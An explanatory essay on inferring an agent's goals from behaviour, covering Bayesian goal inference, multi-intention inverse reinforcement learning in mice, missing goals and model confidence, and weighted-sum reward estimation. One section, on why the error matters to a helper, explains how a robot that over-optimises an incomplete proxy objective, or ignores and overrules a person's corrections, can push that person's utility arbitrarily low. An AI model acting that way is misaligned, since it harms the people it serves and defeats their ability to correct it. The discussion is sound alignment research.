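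But she could have had a subgoal on any square. Suppose the observer gives "no subgoal" a prior of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over 100 squares. A subgoal at (2,1) then starts out a hundredth as probable as no subgoal, and after one walk it is 0.12 times as probable. If she takes the same route on a second morning, it becomes 1.4 times as probable, and after a third morning 17 times. Bayes' rule penalises complicated goals without a separate rule against them, because the prior probability is split among many of them.

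Repeating the same walk wouldn't show which square she meant to visit, though. A subgoal at (2,0) makes her steps 16 times as likely, so it fits slightly better than (2,1). If she came from the north one morning and turned at (2,1) without reaching (2,0), the observer could rule out (2,0). This is why Baker and colleagues varied the starting points.

A subgoal is part of a plan that includes the final goal from the start. The walker could also have gone to (2,1) to post a letter and only then decided what to do next, in which case she achieved one goal and replaced it with another. Or she could have given up on the café without reaching it. The counterfactual test for a goal can separate these explanations:

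- If a gate had blocked the usual way to (2,1), she would have looked for another way there if she had something to do there. If she was only passing through on the way to the café, she wouldn't have cared.
- If she had heard on the way that the library was closed, she would still have posted her letter. But if she was going to (2,1) only to collect a book that she had to return to the library, she would have had no reason to go.

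The changing-goal model doesn't distinguish an achieved goal from an abandoned one, because its chance of a switch is the same on every square. Her first three steps are weak evidence too, since with a letterbox at (2,1) they are only 4/3 times as likely if she was heading for the letterbox as if she was heading for the café. Where she turned is better evidence, because she would have to reach the letterbox before turning if she had a letter to post, whereas she could change her mind anywhere. An observer could use this by making a switch much more likely on a square where the agent has just achieved a goal.

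### Whether observers are right

High correlations show that people's judgements resemble the model's, not that either is correct. In the first two experiments, the experimenters created each path by choosing one destination and then a way past the wall, so no path was made with a change of goal, even when people inferred that the circle had gone from wanting A to wanting B. The participants couldn't have known this, and a real agent that ignored a gap on its way to B might well have changed its mind.

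There is some evidence that people's assumptions suited the animations they saw. Baker and colleagues calculated how probable the whole set of animations was under each of four models, and in every experiment the model that made the set most probable also best matched people's judgements. An ideal learner choosing among the four would therefore have picked that model. But the models were compared as descriptions of the paths, and even the best of them could misdescribe how the agent decides.

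The fitted values of γ are another reason for caution, because the best-fitting γ rose from 0.25 in the first experiment to 0.65 in the second even though the paths were the same. When judging in hindsight, participants apparently assumed that goals changed more often, perhaps because the question suggested that the goal could vary, although the wording of a question doesn't affect how often a real agent changes its goal. Participants had also read that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have made the aliens seem more erratic and so lowered β.

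To check whether an inference is right, we need an agent whose goals we know something about from another source. We could use a simulated agent or a thirsty animal.

### Switching rewards in mice

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) model an animal as having a few reward functions, called intentions. One intention guides each choice, and the chance of switching depends only on the current intention. This resembles the changing-goal model, except that the observer isn't given the possible goals. The observer has to learn at once both what the animal wants and when it switches.

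The method first guesses a reward function for each intention and a table of probabilities for switching between intentions. It then repeats two steps. First, it runs a forward and a backward pass to calculate how probable each intention is at each moment. Second, it updates the switching table and refits each reward function to the moments at which its intention is probable. To refit a reward function, it solves a set of linear equations for rewards that would make a softmax agent choose as the animal did.

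The first test used a simulated agent in a grid of 25 squares. The agent set off for the far corner but had a 30% chance of changing its policy whenever it hit a barrier, and a 50% chance of giving up at the eighth step if it was still on its way. From 1,024 runs, the method recovered almost exactly the average probability that the agent had given up at each step. The best existing method, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that rewards drift smoothly. It overestimated this probability early on and underestimated it after the eighth step.

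The mouse data came from a maze with 127 locations, one of which had water. Two groups of ten mice explored it in the dark for seven hours. The experimenters had restricted one group's water beforehand. Zhu and colleagues fitted models with one to four intentions and held back a fifth of the trajectories for testing. Their method predicted these better than the smooth method did in both groups, and two intentions gave the best balance of fit and simplicity.

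Zhu and colleagues inferred two intentions in the water-restricted mice: "thirsty", which led straight to the water, and "tired", which led back to the entrance. Thirst dominated at the start and gave way later. The mice with free access to water showed no intention of going for water. They first wandered around the maze and then went back to the entrance. This difference agrees with what the experimenters knew independently about which mice were short of water. The "tired" label has less support, because a mouse that heads for the entrance could simply have finished drinking.

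Zhu and colleagues conclude that a mouse's intentions probably change in steps rather than smoothly. The comparison between the two methods is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because in the simulation their method did better even when both methods were limited to one intention. Part of its lead therefore comes from how it fits rewards, not from how it models switches. The gradual fading of thirst in the water-restricted mice doesn't rule out steps, because the curve is an average over 200 trajectories, and many sudden switches at different times would produce the same curve.

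In a third test, nine mice chose between a left and a right spout, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout once a mouse was choosing correctly at least 75% of the time. Two or three intentions fitted about equally well, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret:

- In "exploitation", a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't. It chose correctly on 86% of trials.
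- When "disengaged", it usually stayed after a success but chose at random after a failure.
- In "exploration", it switched spouts whatever had just happened. This rarely lasted more than a few trials and was most common just after the water had moved.

These are probably not three different goals. A mouse that wanted water throughout, but was unsure where to find it, might also try the other spout just after the water moved. The method would record this as a new intention, although only the mouse's beliefs had changed. This is the same problem as with the walker and the closed café.

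*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) infers changing rewards by describing behaviour as a mixture of recurring patterns, or motifs, whose weights vary over time, and then converting those weights into rewards. The conversion needs values that are computable only for discrete states, so the paper checks its inferred rewards in discrete environments and not in freely moving mice.

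### The price of allowing switches

A model that allows more switches can always fit a given trajectory at least as well as one that allows fewer. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) shows that if the reward function can change at every step, even knowing the agent's exact policy at every step doesn't determine the rewards. The observer can choose one number freely for each state at each step and still find rewards that fit. On a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps, that is 1,250 free numbers, compared with 25 under Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's formula for a reward that never changes.

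An observer can always fit the agent's behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action, at each moment, to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. On this account, the walker goes east because she likes going east at that moment, and then goes west because she has started to like going west. However, the account doesn't predict what she would do if roadworks closed the street.

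Inference therefore needs a penalty for switching, which the changing-goal model puts in its prior. A switch from the café to the library makes the walker's five steps nine times as likely as they are under one fixed goal. With a switching chance of 0.25, a switch before a given step is a third as probable as no switch, so one switch is still a better explanation than none. A second switch wouldn't make the steps any more likely, since each one already fits the goal she has at the time. If the chance were 0.05, a switch would be one nineteenth as probable as no switch, and the ninefold improvement would be too small to make up for that.

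For the mice, Zhu and colleagues used a standard criterion that weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. This limits the number of intentions in the model, but doesn't directly limit how often the animal switches between them. They report that some earlier methods, which let the data determine the number of intentions, tended to create redundant ones and switch rapidly among them, making the results hard to interpret.

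Shehab and colleagues look for the rewards that explain the agent's policy with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as a single reward function can explain the policy throughout it. When none can, it starts a new interval. They prove that this always finds the smallest possible number of switches, because no other explanation can cover more time with the same number of intervals.

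The test used a grid of 25 squares, with 50 time steps, five goal switches at random times and ten different sets of random rewards. The algorithm found every switch when it was given the agent's exact policy, but it needed a great many trajectories when it had to estimate the policy. Agreement in the table is 1 for a perfect match with the true stretches between switches and about 0 for a random guess.

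| Trajectories | Average number of switches found | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With too little data, the algorithm misses real goal switches rather than detecting false ones. This is reasonable if goals usually persist, but it would mislead an observer whose subject changes goals often. The method needs so many trajectories partly because it estimates the policy separately for every square at every moment, with no list of likely goals to help.

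The method also pools trajectories by time step, so it assumes that the rewards change on the same schedule in all of them. This assumption would suit a walker who heads for the café until nine every morning and for the library afterwards. If she changes her mind at (2,1) on Monday and at the café door on Tuesday, the observer needs a model that lets her goal change at any step.

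## Why one goal is often too few

A model that lets the walker's goal change still gives her only one goal at a time. Suppose she moves to a house equally far from three places, so distance no longer affects her choice. She scores the café 10 for coffee and 0 for quiet, the library 0 for coffee and 10 for quiet, and a tearoom 6 for each. Every morning she goes to the tearoom.

### A missing goal looks like random choice

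An observer who assumes that she cares only about coffee has to treat these visits as mistakes, because the café has better coffee and is no further away. With the coffee scores as values, the softmax rule gives

P(tearoom) = exp(6β) / (exp(10β) + exp(6β) + 1).

This is a third when β is 0 and close to zero when β is large. The best fit lies in between, where the average coffee score that the model predicts equals the 6 she actually gets:

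(10 exp(10β) + 6 exp(6β)) / (exp(10β) + exp(6β) + 1) = 6.

This simplifies to exp(10β) = 1.5, so β is ln(1.5)/10, or about 0.04. The table compares the result with a model in which coffee and quiet count equally, which gives the three places totals of 10, 10 and 12.

| Place | Coffee only, β = 0.04 | Coffee and quiet, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 40% | 2% |
| Library | 26% | 2% |
| Tearoom | 34% | 96% |

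Even at its best, the coffee-only model predicts more visits to the café than to the tearoom. It gives ten tearoom mornings in a row a probability of about 1 in 52,000, compared with 1 in 59,000 for choosing at random and about 70% for the model with both goals. A quiet-only model does just as badly, with the library in place of the café. Letting her switch between the two goals from morning to morning doesn't help, because the tearoom never gets more than 34% under either goal.

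Her choices are almost perfectly consistent, but the fitted β implies that she chooses almost at random. The observer left out one of her goals and mistook the behavior it would explain for irrationality.

The single goal of being at the tearoom fits every visit she has made, but it can lead to different choices than a liking for coffee and quiet would. Suppose the library starts serving coffee as good as the tearoom's, so that its scores become 6 and 10. A walker who likes coffee and quiet will move to the library, while one whose goal is the tearoom itself will stay where she is. Under the coffee-only model, the two places now score equally.

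### What a low β can mean

The number 0.04 means little by itself. If she had scored the places out of 100, the best β would have been 0.004, and all the probabilities would have been the same. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by fixing the overall size of the goal weights before comparing values of β.

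They then use β to detect missing goals. In their examples, a robot arm learns how to move a cup from a shelf to a table by watching demonstrations. It considers three things a person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When a person gave a slightly clumsy demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot identified the right goal with a moderately high β. A perfect simulated demonstration then kept the cup away from the person's body, which wasn't one of the three. This time the robot gave almost equal probability to all the goals it knew, and the most probability to the lowest values of β.

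For this reason, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) calls β "model confidence" instead of rationality. A low value means that the model explains the person's behaviour badly. The person may be careless, or may be pursuing a goal the model doesn't include.

Repeated choices can help distinguish these possibilities. If the walker chose almost at random, she would go to the café on about four mornings out of ten. Ten mornings without a visit suggest the observer has missed something, though one morning wouldn't be enough. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can sometimes explain a person's input fairly well with the goals it knows, and so mistake a missing goal for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the robot's list of goals grows, since a longer list is more likely to contain something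 that roughly fits.

Economists usually explain apparent randomness by assuming that the person chooses the best option but knows things the observer can't see, according to Rawat and Rust (2026) in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If these unseen factors add random amounts from a particular probability distribution to the value of each option, the choices follow the softmax rule exactly. This assumption fits a walker whose choice depends on which friends happen to be at the café that day. It fits the tearoom example less well, because the tearoom is just as quiet every morning, so the effect of the missing factor never averages out.

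Missing observations can also make experts look irrational. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the hospital's data omit blood pressure, an observer using standard inverse reinforcement learning could conclude that B is better and that 25% of the doctors are choosing badly. The observer may have already listed the doctors' actual goal and lack only a fact about the patients. Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest adjustment to the recorded situation that would make the experts' choices look optimal. This indicates how much information may be missing, but not what it is, and it relies on trusting the experts more than the records.

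Pooling people with different goals can also make consistent choices look random. Suppose one of the walker's friends wants only coffee and another wants only quiet, and the observer fits a single utility function to both friends' choices between pairs of places. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats unseen differences like theirs as hidden context, and shows that a standard method of fitting such choices ranks each option by its *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. The two friends disagree about every pair of the three places, so each place has a Borda count of one half. The fitted utility function would rate all three equally, although neither friend is ever indifferent.

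### Goals that are either satisfied or not

The observer could try to keep the single goal by making it less demanding. Perhaps the agent only wants decent coffee, and the tearoom's is good enough. Most planning programs treat goals this way, as either satisfied or not, which amounts to a utility function with two values.

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argue that such a function leaves out too much. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get them quickly or slowly, get good ones or bad ones, or slip on a peel along the way. Many outcomes with bananas are worse for it than many outcomes without, so a plan made only to reach the goal may serve the monkey badly. Yet an observer who judged the monkey by its goal alone would see nothing irrational in following that plan. The coffee-only observer made the opposite error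 of judging rational behavior to be irrational.

A two-valued function also can't rank successful plans against each other, or failed ones. If "decent coffee" means a score of at least 5, the café and the tearoom satisfy the goal equally well, so the goal doesn't explain why she always picks the tearoom. The observer could add quiet to the goal and require at least 5 for both, which only the tearoom satisfies. But if the tearoom closed, the café, the library and a cellar with no coffee and constant drilling would count as equal failures.

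Treating coffee and quiet as two separate goals doesn't solve the problem if each goal is absolute, meaning that any outcome that satisfies it is at least as good as any that doesn't. The café has decent coffee and the library has none, so the café must be at least as good as the library. But the library is quiet and the café isn't, so the library must be at least as good as the café. The walker must therefore be indifferent between them. The same argument makes her indifferent between the library and any other noisy café with decent coffee, and therefore between two such cafés even if one charges £2 for a cup and the other £50.

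Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) prove in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that absolute goals that are logically independent of each other distinguish only total success, partial success and total failure. Every partial success is equally good, so someone with ten such goals would be indifferent between achieving nine of them and achieving one.

The tearoom's rank then depends on where the observer draws the line. If a score of 5 is enough, the tearoom is a total success that no other option can beat, but if it takes a score of 7, the tearoom is a total failure and no option ranks lower. This description leaves out her actual reason for going there, which is that the tearoom does fairly well on both counts. Such compromises are common. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a doctor who has to weigh suffering, life expectancy, quality of life, costs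 to several parties and the risk of a lawsuit. The textbook notes that these considerations invariably conflict.

### Preferring something with all else equal

Wellman and Doyle instead call G a goal if, however we fix the other features of the outcome, the agent finds the outcome with G at least as good as the one without it. G is a *strict* goal if the agent also finds the outcome with G better in at least one case. They deal only with what makes an outcome desirable, and leave the agent's commitment to its goals to accounts such as Cohen and Levesque's.

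On this definition, the walker can have good coffee as a goal and still prefer the library to the café. The definition doesn't cover that choice, because the two places differ in more than their coffee. It does cover the choice between the tearoom and the library once the library serves equally good coffee, and she then prefers the library because it is quieter. An observer can predict that she will choose the library without knowing how much quiet matters to her.

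When goals compete, the definition doesn't determine which outcome the agent prefers. One outcome ranks above another only if it satisfies every goal that the other does and is the same in all other respects. Doyle and colleagues prove that for any other pair of outcomes, either one can come first in a preference order that respects all the goals. So if a walker wants both coffee and quiet, those goals are equally consistent with her always going to the café and with her always going to the tearoom. To rule out either pattern, the observer has to estimate how much each goal matters to her.

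Wanting two things together also doesn't imply wanting either by itself. Most people would rather wear both shoes than none, but would rather wear none than only one. So an observer who splits a combined goal into parts can't assume that each part is a goal too.

Whether something is a goal can depend on how the observer describes the outcomes. In another of Wellman and Doyle's examples, someone prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain but not on dry days. If the description lists "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" as separate features, wearing a raincoat isn't a goal, because the preference reverses with the weather. If the observer replaces "out in the rain" with two other features, "wearing a raincoat in the dry" and "not wearing one in the dry", wearing a raincoat becomes a goal. On a dry day, taking off the coat changes both of those features, so nobody can take it off and keep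 everything else the same. That leaves only rainy days to compare, and on those the person prefers to wear the coat.

One remedy is to look for a more basic goal, such as staying dry. Another is to include the condition in the goal, as in "wearing a raincoat when it rains". Either way, the observer needs some idea of why the person wants to wear the raincoat before deciding which conditions to hold equal.

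### Why the error matters to a helper

Suppose a friend with a car uses the coffee-only model and offers the walker a lift. The friend thinks the walker's tearoom visits are mistakes and drives her to the café. The low β doesn't prevent this, because the friend still believes she wants coffee. If anything, it gives the friend more reason to overrule her.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot in this position could either stop and ask what the person means, or ignore any correction it can't explain and carry on with the original task. Ignoring the correction seems much worse if the person was objecting to the noise.

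A trip to the café costs her only 2 points, but a helper who can change the world can do more damage. Suppose the friend takes over the tearoom and can improve its coffee only with bigger and louder machines, so that

quiet = 9 − coffee² / 12.

Her utility is still coffee plus quiet, and negative quiet is noise, which she would give something up to avoid. The friend starts with no coffee and keeps improving on that.

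| Coffee | Quiet | Her total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 10.4 | 0 | 10.4 |
| 12 | −3 | 9 |
| 24 | −39 | −15 |

Every row is better than the last by the friend's measure, but by hers the rows improve only until coffee reaches 6. They then get worse, because each further point of coffee lowers quiet by more than one point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. A robot acts for a person who cares about several attributes of the world, but its objective, the *proxy*, includes only some of them. Their theorem says that the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any level you care to name if these conditions hold:

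- The person always prefers more of each attribute, but more of any attribute uses up some limited resource.
- The proxy never changes, rises with every attribute it includes, and the robot pushes it as high as it will go.
- For every level of utility, the achievable states that are at least that good lie within a bounded region. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad.
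- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The table shows why the last condition matters. If quiet could never fall below 0, the friend would have to stop with coffee at 10.4, which is worse for her than the best tearoom but better than the one she started with. She ends up worse off than at the start only if quiet can fall below −3.

Diminishing returns help to produce the bounded region. Giving up a little quiet yields about twice as much coffee when coffee is at 3, but only half as much when coffee is at 12. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the region is bounded if the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as each attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to both utility and resource use, and the resources needed for a further unit never fall below some positive minimum. If the region isn't bounded, some incomplete proxies aren't guaranteed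 to cause harm. A robot could maximise one of them for ever while the person's utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

The paper illustrates the theorem with a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement quality, total utility first rises, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens with any other pair. The example is hypothetical, and the theorem describes what happens in the limit, so a weak optimiser, or one switched off early, might only increase utility.

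One protection is to forbid the robot from changing anything its objective omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the tearoom this rule would be safe but useless, because the friend couldn't improve the coffee without reducing the quiet. The rule is also hard to enforce when nobody can list everything the objective omits.

The person can also keep updating the objective. The walker could ask for better coffee until its score reached 6, then tell her friend to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee improvement if the objective always contains the attributes that currently give the person the most utility per unit of resource. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes, and whenever it reduces one attribute, it must use the freed resources to raise another. If the robot might waste resources, the best anyone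 can guarantee is no change, by switching it off immediately.

### When one goal is enough

Defenders of single-goal models can reply that any coherent set of goals can be combined into one utility function. If there are finitely many outcomes and the agent can rank them all without cycles, we can number them from worst to best, giving ties the same number. If coffee and quiet count equally, the café and the library get 1 and the tearoom gets 2. The walker then has one goal, to get the highest number. (If she also has to choose between gambles, her preferences must meet further conditions.) Bobu and colleagues similarly say that a single cost function could in principle represent any consistent ranking of trajectories, although a robot has to search a smaller family of functions to keep the calculation manageable.

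This is correct, but the objection still holds. The function can put the tearoom above the café only if it takes quiet into account, so it has to contain the same trade-offs as the separate goals. The coffee-only model was also a single function, and it failed because it left out quiet. A bare list of numbers also doesn't give a value for a fourth place. If a new café scores 8 for coffee and 3 for quiet, the observer needs to know that the numbers came from adding the two scores. The new café's total is then 11, so she should stay with the tearoom.

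A better defence of assuming one goal is that it often predicts well over a short span. The trade-off between coffee and quiet affects where the walker goes, but has little effect on which way she turns at the next corner once she has set off for the tearoom. According to Fisac and colleagues, models that assume a known destination often predict people's movements accurately. Goals also save effort, since Wellman and Doyle point out that a planner with a goal has fewer things to keep track of and can easily tell when to stop, whereas maximising a full utility function can take far more computation.

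The length of the span depends on whether anything else the person cares about comes up. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a small drone that shares a room with a person and predicts that she will walk straight to her destination. She steps round some spilled coffee that isn't in the drone's model. A drone with fixed confidence in its model would keep predicting the direct route and could fly too close to her. Their drone updates its estimate of this confidence, β, after every step she takes. When she leaves the direct route, β falls, the drone's predictions spread out over more of the room, and it gives her more space.

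One inferred goal is enough for a drone that only has to keep out of a person's way. A robot deciding whether to mop the floor would also need to account for the person's dislike of wet shoes.

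## Estimating how much each goal counts

Once an observer knows that the walker wants both coffee and quiet, they still have to find out how much of one she would give up for the other. The usual model is a *weighted sum*:

U(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_k f_k(x)

Here f₁(x) is the score of outcome x on the first goal, f₂(x) its score on the second, and so on. The *goal weight* w₁ is the amount of utility that each point on the first goal adds. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how she ranks outcomes, so we can choose weights that sum to 1. With two goals, this leaves one unknown, because if coffee has weight w, quiet has weight 1 − w.

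### Narrowing down a weight

The café scored 10 for coffee and 0 for quiet, the library 0 and 10, and the tearoom 6 for each. If w is the weight she gives coffee and 1 − w the weight she gives quiet, the café is worth 10w to her, the library 10(1 − w), and the tearoom 6 whatever w is. She goes to the tearoom, so neither 10w nor 10(1 − w) can be more than 6, which means w must lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

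Suppose the tearoom and the library then close for a week, and she goes to a bakery that scores 7 for coffee and 4 for quiet instead of the café. She gives up 3 points of coffee for 4 points of quiet. That is worthwhile only if 3w is at most 4(1 − w), so w is at most 4/7, or about 0.57.

An observer who can influence the agent's options can choose the next test. A canteen that scores 5 for each goal is worth 5 to her, and the café beats it only if her coffee weight, w, is more than 0.5. Seeing which she chooses would cut the remaining range of w roughly in half. If a later choice required w to be below 0.4, either she made a mistake or fixed weights can't express her preferences.

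### The scale behind a weight

Suppose w is 0.5, and the observer starts measuring quiet out of 100 instead of out of 10. The walker's preferences haven't changed, but each point of quiet is now worth a tenth as much to her. The weights go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.05, or 0.91 and 0.09 after dividing by their sum. Someone who saw only these figures would think she hardly minded noise.

We therefore can't interpret a weight until we know what one point on its scale represents. On the original scales, equal weights mean that going from the worst coffee on the list to the best is worth as much to her as going from the noisiest place to the quietest. This comparison stays true when the units change, but it depends on which places are on the list.

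### A weight is not a probability

A probability of 0.5 for coffee describes how unsure the observer is, while a weight of 0.5 describes how the walker makes trade-offs. Suppose Ana is sure that the walker has only one goal, but thinks it equally likely to be coffee or quiet. Ben is sure that the walker has both goals, with equal weights. If the walker makes no mistakes, Ana expects to find the walker at the café or the library and never at the tearoom, while Ben expects to find her at the tearoom every morning.

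If Ana and Ben each had to choose a place for her once, they would both pick the tearoom. Ana calculates that the café and the library each have an even chance of being worth 10 or 0, which averages 5. The tearoom is worth 6 either way. Ben gets the same three numbers, because he multiplies the scores by weights of 0.5 where Ana multiplies them by probabilities of 0.5.

But if Ana and Ben had to choose for ten mornings, they should do different things. Ana should try the café first and see how the walker likes it. If the walker wants coffee, ten mornings at the café give her 100 points. If she wants quiet, she gets nothing on the first morning and 90 points from nine mornings at the library. The average is 95, compared with 60 for ten mornings at the tearoom. Ben would learn nothing from trying the café, and by his reckoning it would lower the walker's total by a point.

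Ana's assumption also means she can't learn from what the walker does. Under the softmax rule, a coffee-lover and a quiet-lover are equally unlikely to go to the tearoom, so after a hundred visits there, Ana would still give each goal a probability of 0.5.

An observer can also be unsure about the weights. If they began by thinking every coffee weight from 0 to 1 was equally likely, and then saw the walker choose the tearoom and the bakery, they should think there is about a 42% chance that coffee counts for more than quiet.

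### Matching what the agent gets

Estimating weights by watching an expert owes much to Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They point out that driving means balancing a safe distance from other cars, a reasonable speed, a preferred lane and much else. They can drive, but they don't think they could write down the right weights. Engineers often adjust such weights by hand until a robot behaves as they want.

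Abbeel and Ng describe each state by a list of features φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit something, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. They then define the *feature expectations* of a policy π, which are the total amounts of each feature that the policy can expect to collect, with later amounts discounted:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π]

The value of a policy is the weighted sum of its feature expectations. If a learner's feature expectations match the expert's, the learner does as well as the expert whatever the true weights are. The algorithm looks for such a match:

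1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. (The algorithm limits the overall size of the weights, since otherwise it could widen the margin just by making them larger.)
3. If the margin is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

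For the walker's choice of place, the features are coffee and quiet, and she gets 6 of each. Suppose the algorithm starts with the café, which gives 10 coffee and 0 quiet. She gets 4 less coffee and 6 more quiet, so the weights with the widest margin are in the ratio −4 to 6. These weights imply that she dislikes coffee, and they make the library the best place. The algorithm then finds weights that make the tearoom beat both the café and the library by the widest margin. These are equal weights, which give the tearoom a total of 12 and the others 10 each. The tearoom is now the best place and gives the same coffee and quiet as she gets, so the algorithm stops.

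The algorithm chose equal weights because they gave the widest margin, but any coffee weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would also send her to the tearoom. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's true weights, and they guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the expert. That is enough for a helper who takes her to the tearoom, but not for predicting whether she would go to the café or the library if the tearoom closed.

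In their driving test, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car was always faster than the rest of the traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. The learned controllers imitated all five styles. These are four of the 15 weights behind each one:

| Style | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off the road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
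| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.108 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.009 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

The collision weights have the signs we would expect, and the weight for the driver who ignored other cars is close to zero. But for the driver who returned to the road only to hit cars, the algorithm gave the right lane a slightly higher weight than the roadside, even though that driver spent 71% of the time off the road. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, though their theory doesn't guarantee this. They also chose each controller by inspecting the ones the algorithm produced, so the match between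 driver and controller is partly due to their selection.

A second test used a grid of 16,384 squares divided into 64 regions, a few of which gave rewards. The algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions, because 64 weights are enough to work out what to do on every square. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

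### Maximum entropy

Matching features doesn't single out one way of behaving. Someone who goes to the canteen every morning gets an average of 5 for coffee and 5 for quiet, and so does someone who alternates between the café and the library. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this ambiguity with a principle from statistics. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the agent's features, they choose the one with the highest *entropy*, which is the one that spreads probability most evenly. It therefore favours no path for any reason beyond its features. When actions have certain results, this distribution has the form

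P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ).

Here ζ is a path, f_ζ lists the total amount of each feature along it, and θ lists the weights. The weighted sum θ · f_ζ is the path's reward, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

To find the weights, Ziebart and colleagues compare what the agent gets with what the model predicts:

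1. Start with any weights, such as zero for everything.
2. Calculate the average amount of each feature on the paths that the model predicts.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the agent gets more of than predicted, and lower the weight of each one it gets less of, in proportion to the gap.
4. Repeat until the gaps close.

Step 2 uses two passes because listing every path would take far too long. The backward pass adds up exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from each state, which gives the probability of each action. The forward pass then calculates how often the model visits each state. If actions have uncertain results, the method assumes, as an approximation, that the uncertainty has little effect on behaviour.

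Suppose that over 20 mornings the walker goes to the tearoom 15 times, the café four times and the library once. Her averages are 6.5 for coffee and 5 for quiet. With zero weights, the model predicts each place equally often, which gives averages of about 5.3 for both coffee and quiet. The first adjustment therefore raises the weight of coffee and lowers the weight of quiet. The model then predicts too many visits to the café and too little quiet, so the weight of quiet goes up again. The weights settle at about 1.08 for coffee and 0.94 for quiet, where the predicted share of visits to each place matches hers exactly.

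The weights, each divided by their sum, are 0.53 for coffee and 0.47 for quiet. Because she went elsewhere five times, we get a single estimate instead of a range. It slightly favours coffee because she went to the café more often than to the library. The size of the original weights also matters, since it plays the same role as β. Doubling both would leave the trade-off between coffee and quiet the same, but the model would predict more frequent visits to the tearoom. If she had gone to the tearoom every morning, larger weights would always have fitted better, so the estimates would have grown without limit.

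In this example the method gives the same answer as the softmax rule, but the two differ when a path contains several choices. Suppose two lanes leave her street. One goes straight to the café, the other forks into two alleys that also lead there, and all three routes are equally long. A softmax walker chooses at each junction, so she takes the direct lane half the time and each alley a quarter of the time. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues object that the softmax rule makes routes less likely just because they pass more junctions, and that under this rule the best policy may not be the most probable one.

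They tested the method on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. They described each route with 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and tried to predict the drivers' routes on the other 7,403, given where each trip began and ended.

| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
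|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Cheapest route, with weights learned under the softmax rule | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The advantage over the softmax rule was statistically significant but small. Learning weights of any kind helped more, because drivers evidently care about more than speed. Ziebart and colleagues expressed the weights in seconds of driving. For example, each additional road segment on a route counted as 1.4 seconds.

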